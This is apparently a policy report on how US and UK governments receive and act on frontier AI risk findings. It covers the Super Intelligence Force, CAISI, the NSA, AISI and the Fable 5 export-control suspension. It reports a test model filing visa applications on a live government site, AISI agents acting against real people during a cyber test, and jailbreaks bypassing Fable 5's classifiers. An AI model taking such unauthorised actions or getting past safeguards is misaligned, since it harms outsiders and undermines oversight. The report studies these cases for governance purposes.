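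The order bars using this section to require a licence or any other government approval before release. It also relies on existing budgets. Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that a White House official said in early August that the framework had met its deadline. The government has not published the framework.

The order also creates an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury, which coordinates the search for flaws in ordinary software, confirms that they are real and helps distribute fixes. Unlike the clearinghouse that researchers proposed in 2024, it does not handle reports on models, so a developer with a worrying test result would have no reason to send it there. Gold Eagle has much the same purpose and started in the month when the clearinghouse was due, so the two are probably the same project.

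The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary process could miss a danger if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

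The benchmark is also limited to cyber abilities, so a model that gave exceptional help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

### The AI czar and the Super Intelligence Force

"AI czar" is an informal title for the official who coordinates AI policy for the president. David Sacks, a technology investor, held the post in Trump's second term but had left it by July 2026. He leads the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts.

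Jay Clayton took over as czar in October. He had become director of national intelligence in August, which already made him the president's principal intelligence adviser. Clayton is a lawyer who has chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and served as a federal prosecutor. He helped to set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice but has never been an AI researcher, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

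Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a social media post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Michael is the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and Kupor runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

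The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the federal government should play. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend improvements, including ones that use existing government powers.

Accounts of the Super Intelligence Force's charter differ, and the White House released few details at first. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both lists could be correct but incomplete.

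The sources differ more importantly on the Force's task. Townhall and STL.News describe a review of how reporting works now and how the government could respond better. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the deadline runs from the announcement, but Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which gives 12 February.

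### What the Force has done since October

The Force had its first case within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for developers to report incidents. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from Sacks's science council, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Stan notes that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. But two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's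 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The day after the meeting, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The ninth is "Notify Government". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. An incident counts even if it harms no outsiders. The practices also cover near misses, which could easily have become incidents.

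This definition covers much more than California's. If developers follow the practices, federal officials could hear about a model that escaped a test environment before it hurt anyone. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies have left scoring incidents by severity for future work. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker tricks a model into taking, because the practices treat those as instructed. The Force's review includes jailbreaks, so Michael will need a broader definition for his system.

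In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's impact remains to be seen. Its connection to Clayton's group could discourage developers from reporting. NASA collects pilots' reports but can't punish the pilots, whereas the leader of Clayton's group runs an enforcement agency, and federal prosecutors have direct contact with the group. Unless Michael's design limits how those agencies can use a report, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible.

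The Force combines a trusted adviser with a committee. Clayton can take a warning straight to the president, which should make this the fastest federal route in an emergency. But all four leaders have other demanding jobs, and the Force is not a testing laboratory, so it will need CAISI, the NSA or outside experts to verify the information it receives. The Force also depends on the president's continued interest. Hindustan Times reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

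### Where a biological finding would go

None of the three routes covers the biological case from earlier. Suppose the developer decides, five weeks before release, to tell the federal government that its model gives serious help with a biological hazard. The NSA's benchmark doesn't measure this. Michael's system is for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar failures, and none has occurred. The finding isn't a control incident either, because the evaluator instructed the model to give the help.

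CAISI is the natural recipient, since it studies biological misuse. It could repeat the test if the developer agreed, but it has no power to delay a release. To get a release delayed, it would have to persuade another part of the government to act. The Commerce Department took such action in June, when it forced the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. The developer could also call Clayton, whom the president listens to, but he would need specialists to tell him whether the evaluator was right.

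### What the White House Accord adds

AI company executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as designed. They also said they would work to prevent their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

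The Accord's main contribution is a possible new source of assessments, since an auditor inside a company might notice a problem that the company has missed or would prefer not to mention. However, the reported terms do not name a government office to receive the auditors' findings. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the Accord that could choose one.

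The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments AI companies made to it in 2023. The working group could avoid this mistake by stating what evidence each company must provide and who will read it.

### The rival proposals

The most demanding bill is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as MeriTalk reported.

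The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take up to 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would build on civilian institutions instead. It includes rules for transparency, security testing and incident reporting. Khan calculates that it implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current funding. Obernolte has also called on Congress to establish CAISI permanently within NIST, which would make it harder for a future administration to abolish.

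OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June, the same day as the executive order. It wants Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to computers cleared for classified work. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

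Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft testing, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Is access compulsory? | Time allowed | Can the government stop a release? | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under the order | The developer can proceed |
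| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Generally, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | The developer can proceed |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI is ready | A period that Congress would set | No | The developer can proceed without penalty |

All three let a developer proceed when the government is late. Without such a rule, an understaffed office could hold up a harmless product for months. Khan objects that under OpenAI's plan, models would get less scrutiny when evaluators are overworked. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The Gottheimer bill includes an extension, but the developer can still release the model when the extension ends.

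The government's ability to review models on time depends heavily on staffing, as a rough calculation shows. Khan counts about five frontier developers. If each submits a new or substantially modified model every two months, the government receives 30 a year. If one team takes six weeks to review a model, it can complete between eight and nine a year. Two teams would complete about 17, and the other 13 models could go on sale unreviewed. Four teams could review all 30, but if all five companies submitted models on the same day, the fifth model would wait six weeks for a free team and its review would end in the twelfth week, well after the 60-day limit. A developer could even deliberately submit its model when it knew the queue was long.

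OpenAI's plan also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that the override could take effect long before CAISI is ready to carry out its role. If Congress removed California's and New York's reporting duties first, officials could lose the quarterly summaries about internal use and have no federal report to replace them. A clause keeping the state duties in force until the first federal evaluations were complete would avoid this gap.

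### A civilian office or an intelligence agency?

The best argument for sending assessments to the NSA is that it already has secure computers, staff with security clearances and people who study foreign hackers, while CAISI lacks these. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with what hostile governments can already do, which a civilian tester would have difficulty learning. Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents developers from training their models on the questions. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews.

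Khan points out that to gain these advantages, CAISI would need staff with clearances and a way for other agencies to contribute secret information to evaluations run by the Commerce Department. No usable arrangements for this existed in June 2026.

But the NSA would also have an interest in using the abilities it was judging. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review period lets agencies examine models for offensive as well as defensive cyber uses. The presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models available to their staff. An agency that wanted to use a model's ability to break into foreign networks might be slow to recommend removing that ability. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the tests and results would be secret.

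Another problem is that the Gottheimer bill would make the NSA responsible for reviewing biological and chemical dangers, which are far from its usual work. The NSA would have to borrow specialists from other agencies, whereas CAISI already works on these subjects.

A civilian office can talk more easily to universities, independent evaluators and foreign counterparts such as AISI, and it can publish its methods so that others can find mistakes. Companies may be more open with an office that doesn't spy or prosecute. But CAISI's record in 2026 shows how vulnerable such an office is when it has little money and no permanent leader, since the White House could remove its director within a week.

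A civilian office seems the better first recipient for most findings, with the NSA testing cyber abilities on its behalf. October's joint practices show that the two agencies and CISA can at least write guidance together. This would work only if Congress gave the civilian office enough staff with security clearances to understand what the NSA told it. With CAISI's present budget, the NSA would probably make most of the judgements itself.

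### Should developers have a choice?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how quickly it started. The administration had a framework two months after the order, without waiting for Congress, and five leading companies were already working with CAISI. Clayton says that companies and officials need a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that doesn't hold back development. People tend to speak more freely when they choose to take part. A voluntary scheme can also change as tests improve, whereas a law might lock in a poor definition for years.

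Khan points out that four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. She expects similar arguments over the meaning of phrases in OpenAI's plan such as "severe risk" and "dangerous model behavior".

Voluntary access is weak because the companies officials most need to hear from are the most likely not to take part. A careful developer loses little by showing its model to CAISI, but one that has cut its testing short, or fears what an evaluator would find, can choose not to ask for a review. A company that waits 30 days while a rival releases its model may also decide not to volunteer again.

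The administration's use of other powers also makes the choice less free than it looks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Fable 5 suspension affects companies' willingness to comply. Some companies may cooperate to stay on good terms with officials, while others may conclude that evidence they volunteer could be used to justify suspending their product.

Compulsory access would cover companies that don't take part voluntarily, but it would not by itself give the government power over releases. OpenAI's plan would make access compulsory and leave the release decision to the developer, which limits the damage if CAISI makes a mistake or comes under political pressure. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for the gravest ones, because publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

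Congress could consider a duty to provide access and test results separately from a power to stop a release. The duty would be a fairly small burden on companies, and it would give officials information that they now receive only when companies choose to share it. The power to stop a release needs more safeguards, such as written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal. Passing the duty first would let officials find out how many models they can review before they start blocking releases.

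## How does the United Kingdom combine a testing institute with a prime minister's adviser?

The United Kingdom's AISI tests frontier models and reports to ministers, and the prime minister has also had a personal adviser on AI. Jade Leung held the adviser's post for just over a year, until the end of September 2026, while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer.

### AISI's place in government

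AISI started in November 2023 and belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's work among other departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments. Two days later, a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that contains Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. These descriptions are compatible, and both place AISI in the part of government that serves the Prime Minister directly. AISI's website still listed the old department at the end of November.

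AISI is well funded for an office of its kind. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, going by figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That would pay for about 150 people at the cost per person in the 2024 clearinghouse proposal.

AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. In 2024 it used the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It runs quick automated tests first. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff test the model by hand, and if that also raises concerns, outside specialists may examine it for several weeks. This saves time, but a dangerous ability that the quick tests miss may never get a closer look. AISI listed such misses among its unsolved problems.

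AISI also has partners for findings that need other expertise. When the government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Home Office and the NCSC as partners. In London, the biological finding that had no clear destination in Washington would go to AISI, which could repeat the evaluator's test and ask defence scientists how serious the danger was.

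But AISI could do this only if the developer let it use the model, and it could not stop the release whatever it found. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* (2026). A Cabinet Office spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. AISI can test a withheld model once it is on sale, but by then attackers can use it too.

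### What the public can see of a test

Only part of what happened with Astra is public. AISI tested it around the start of September, a few weeks after OpenAI warned about the model's cyber abilities, and published the Zero Energy results on 1 December.

There is no public account of how long AISI had Astra before the release, what it told OpenAI, or whether a minister saw the results in time to ask for a delay. Because testing by hand takes a week or more, a few days of access would have allowed little beyond automated tests. The Zero Energy runs may have come later, since they included the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published the success rates from the April tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but there is also no public record of when ministers first heard them.

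### The November letter

On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister a warning about AI systems that help to build their successors. They wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that the prospect of such systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

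Much of the directors' evidence came from the developers, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In August, Anthropic's Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that many of the figures were the companies' own estimates, and that a shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress. AISI would need to see how the companies' researchers spend their time to check figures like these, because it cannot check them by testing a model.

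The directors also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn about new abilities very late.

On 30 November Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He included the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain". By contrast, the version of the American estimate on Iraq that reached its readers left out much of the analysts' doubt.

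Burnham announced at the same hearing that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he had AISI publish the letter that afternoon. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that he had spoken to AISI in the preceding days, and to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. What AISI told him is not public. He quoted the letter in Parliament a day after its date, so AISI may have written it expecting publication and, if so, may have left out the most sensitive details.

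The Prime Minister acted within a day of the letter, but the information in it was more than ten weeks old. Anthropic had announced its 26 per cent figure in September. The week before the letter, a cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Ough as saying it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Without the attack, the letter might have had much less effect.

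### Who has advised the Prime Minister

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser, left for personal reasons at the end of July 2025, and Leung replaced him in August. She had led governance work at OpenAI before joining AISI (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). She divided her time between Downing Street and AISI and reported to both the technology secretary and the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

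Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Burnham had created in July to carry out his AI strategy. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new prime minister's adviser "in due course". The government was still looking for one in late October, according to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

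Several other people can take a finding to Burnham. Lord Vallance, who presented SAGE's advice during the pandemic, chairs the Taskforce. Ollie Ilott is its senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

| Post | Holder in autumn 2026 | Route to the Prime Minister |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's AI adviser | No successor to Leung by late October | Direct |
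| Chair of the AI Taskforce | Lord Vallance | Direct |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan | Attends Cabinet and leads the Taskforce |
| Director general of the AI Taskforce | Ollie Ilott | Through the AI minister and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service |
| Directors of AISI | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Wrote to him directly in November |
| Vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce | Jade Leung | Through AISI and the Taskforce |

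With so many routes, one official's absence is unlikely to hold up a warning, but each person may assume that someone else has passed it on. None of the announcements names the person who must call the Prime Minister if AISI finds something urgent at the weekend.

The public also knows little about how the government handles these people's conflicts of interest. Alongside her new roles, Leung has a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and the Cabinet Office announcement doesn't mention any rules for keeping the jobs separate. Hoover doesn't develop frontier models, so the risk is modest. Her earlier job at OpenAI raised a more direct question, since AISI tests the company's models. Nothing suggests that it affected her judgement. If the government published a list of interests and a rule on standing aside, like the rule Khan proposes for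 CAISI's staff, outsiders could judge whether conflicts are handled properly.

### One person in both posts

An adviser who also helps lead the testing can explain a result better than anyone who has only read the summary. If the Prime Minister had asked Leung whether a cyber test was realistic, she could have told him the same day that the simulated network had no human defenders, and what her team planned to try next.

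She would also have been judging her own institute's work. An adviser who relies on the same tests as the institute will probably make the same mistakes, so her second opinion adds little. AISI's scientists might have struggled to tell the Prime Minister that they disagreed with their chief technology officer, because she was the obvious person to pass the message on.

The difficulty would have been greatest in August 2026, when AISI's agents acted against real people during a cyber test. Leung was then both the Prime Minister's adviser and one of the leaders of the institute responsible. Burnham needed advice on the incident from somebody with no part in running AISI, whoever briefed him.

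The posts were separate from October, and the November letter shows that AISI could reach the Prime Minister without going through an adviser. A new adviser from outside the institute could question its findings and ask another evaluator to repeat an important test. But according to EconoTimes, the job also covers AI's effect on employment and its use in public services, which could leave little time for reading test results.

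AISI's new location creates a different problem, because it shares an office and a minister with the Taskforce, which exists mainly to spread the use of AI and increase growth. An official who wants hospitals to adopt a model quickly may not welcome a finding that its safeguards are weak. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, but a future prime minister could ask it to keep one private. Findings would be harder to suppress if AISI reported regularly to a parliamentary committee, as Egan and colleagues proposed for American officials.

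### Should AISI have legal powers?

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The same month, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on developing superintelligence safely.

The report about Anthropic's withheld model is a good argument for legislation, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme just when its results would matter most. Another argument, from AISI's letter, is that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check developers' work and developers to report incidents quickly. So far he has asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing. The standards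 AISI is drafting, on subjects such as monitoring models and being open about automated research, will also be voluntary.

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that companies tell a tester more when it has no power to punish them. AISI described itself in 2024 as a constructive partner that helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and a company expecting a fine might hide the weaknesses that AISI could help it fix. A regulator that had to approve each release would also be promising a level of safety that AISI said in 2024 its tests couldn't certify.

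Britain also has limited leverage over companies based in the United States. A developer that disliked a British law could delay releasing a model in Britain. British officials would then know less about the model, while attackers abroad could still use it against British targets.

These objections apply mainly to a power to block releases. A law could instead require developers to give AISI access, and leave enforcement to a separate regulator so that AISI remained a testing body. The NASA reporting system for pilots depends on a similar separation. An access law would have prevented a company from withholding from AISI a model it wanted to sell in Britain. It would also need to cover models that companies use internally and may never release, because AISI's directors were worried about those too.

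## What happened when an executive's warning led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take two frontier models off the market, about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised a concern by telephone. No American law was written to let officials stop a release, and AISI cannot stop one either. Many details of the case come from officials and company staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts conflict on important points.

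### From the release to the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the strongest the company had ever applied. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking.

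Before the release, the US government, AISI and several private firms had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public contest produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release date several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

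Researchers at Amazon then found a way around part of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

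*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, who said Jassy raised the jailbreak on a scheduled call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another unnamed person, who said Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. The accounts differ on whether officials had sought an outside opinion or heard about the jailbreak largely by chance. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

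Events moved quickly the next day.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet | Unnamed officials |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source |
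| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order | Anthropic, publicly |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Press reports |

An administration official told Axios that the conversations began earlier and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Officials seem to have expected this. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, an unnamed US official said that Amodei rang Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

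### What officials checked before the order

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and had joined some of the calls with Amodei. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

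An unnamed White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". According to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot (2026), security researchers began testing Amazon's claims shortly after Jassy's conversations. None of these accounts gives the test results or shows that anyone had finished testing by 5:21 pm on Friday.

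Verification required answering two questions: whether the jailbreak worked, and whether it gave an attacker anything new. A tester with Amazon's report could probably have answered the first overnight, and Anthropic didn't deny that the method got past a safeguard. Answering the second meant testing other models on the same tasks. No public evidence shows that officials made this comparison before the order.

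Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked about it in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Their questions included whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, and which evaluators had taken part. An administration official had already told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. But that claim concerns everything the underlying model can do, and the jailbreak may have released only a small part of it.

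### A narrow flaw in a dangerous model

The administration had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users, and outsiders had got past one of them within days. A foreign intelligence service with more time and money might get much further. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued in its newsletter *AISN #75* that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose risks as large as those that would lead governments to intervene with other technologies.

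Officials also had reasons to doubt Anthropic's assurances. The company had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier Mythos model, and later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Jassy's warning reached people who were already considering them.

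According to one unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Some later accounts connected the group to Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's report does not. If this suspicion was a major reason for the order, Anthropic addressed only some of the government's concerns in its calls on Friday.

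Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no unusual capability. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight other models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but most of those models were on public sale, so others can repeat the test.

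Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, then organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* against the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders. They also asked the government to commit to an open and scientific process for handling AI risk assessments.

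The number of signatures adds little, because many signatories probably relied on Moussouris's reading of Amazon's report. But they use competing models in their daily work and were well placed to judge whether Fable 5's behaviour was unusual.

The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. The government has not published a test showing that the method unlocked an ability that other models lacked. Officials had a stronger case for worrying about what a better jailbreak might do, but that worry had applied since Anthropic released the model, and the government had reportedly let the release go ahead.

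### Who decided, and on what written grounds

Lutnick signed the order, and an unnamed US official told Axios that he acted at President Trump's direction. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that they did not review this letter and did not need to. Executive Order 14409, the president's scheme for testing models, was ten days old and ruled out compulsory licensing, so officials who wanted to act at once had to use a different legal authority.

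The public learned the exact wording only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence for access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

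Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the stated legal basis as odd. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also casts doubt on whether answering a user's prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). A company made a similar argument in a lawsuit against the government on 23 June.

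The decision had a named author but almost no written reasons, so it met only half of the accountability test. The lack of reasons also made it hard for Anthropic to reply, because the company had to work out part of the accusation for itself. On the evening of the order, it said that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" was the basis of the directive.

The two sides describe the calls on 12 June differently. According to David Sacks, the president's outside adviser on science and technology, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". It also reports that Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw anything, and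 that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

These versions can be reconciled. Amodei thought the flaw was minor and wanted to see the evidence, and officials who already thought it was serious took this as a refusal. A short written summary of the evidence, sent with the first call, would have let both sides argue about the same evidence. It need not have delayed the order, since more than four hours passed between the 1 pm ultimatum and the letter.

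### Amazon's several interests

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that Amazon also supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. Amazon sells access to those models through its cloud service and was among the first companies to receive Mythos for defensive work. But it also competes with Anthropic, because it develops its own general-purpose models.

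A shutdown threatened the value of Amazon's investment and its income from selling the model. This makes the warning more believable, because people rarely exaggerate a risk when doing so could lose them money. But a rival's absence from the market could help Amazon's own models. No public evidence suggests that this motivated Jassy, who reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected his comments to lead to export controls.

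If officials could test the executive's claim, they didn't need to work out his motives. Otherwise, they would have had to decide how much to trust someone who was an investor, supplier and competitor. No public account mentions a request that he disclose those interests.

According to unnamed sources, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The sources did not name the companies or say what they had found, so they may all have been passing on Amazon's result. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a jailbreak claim by another researcher, so at least one warning may have been separate.

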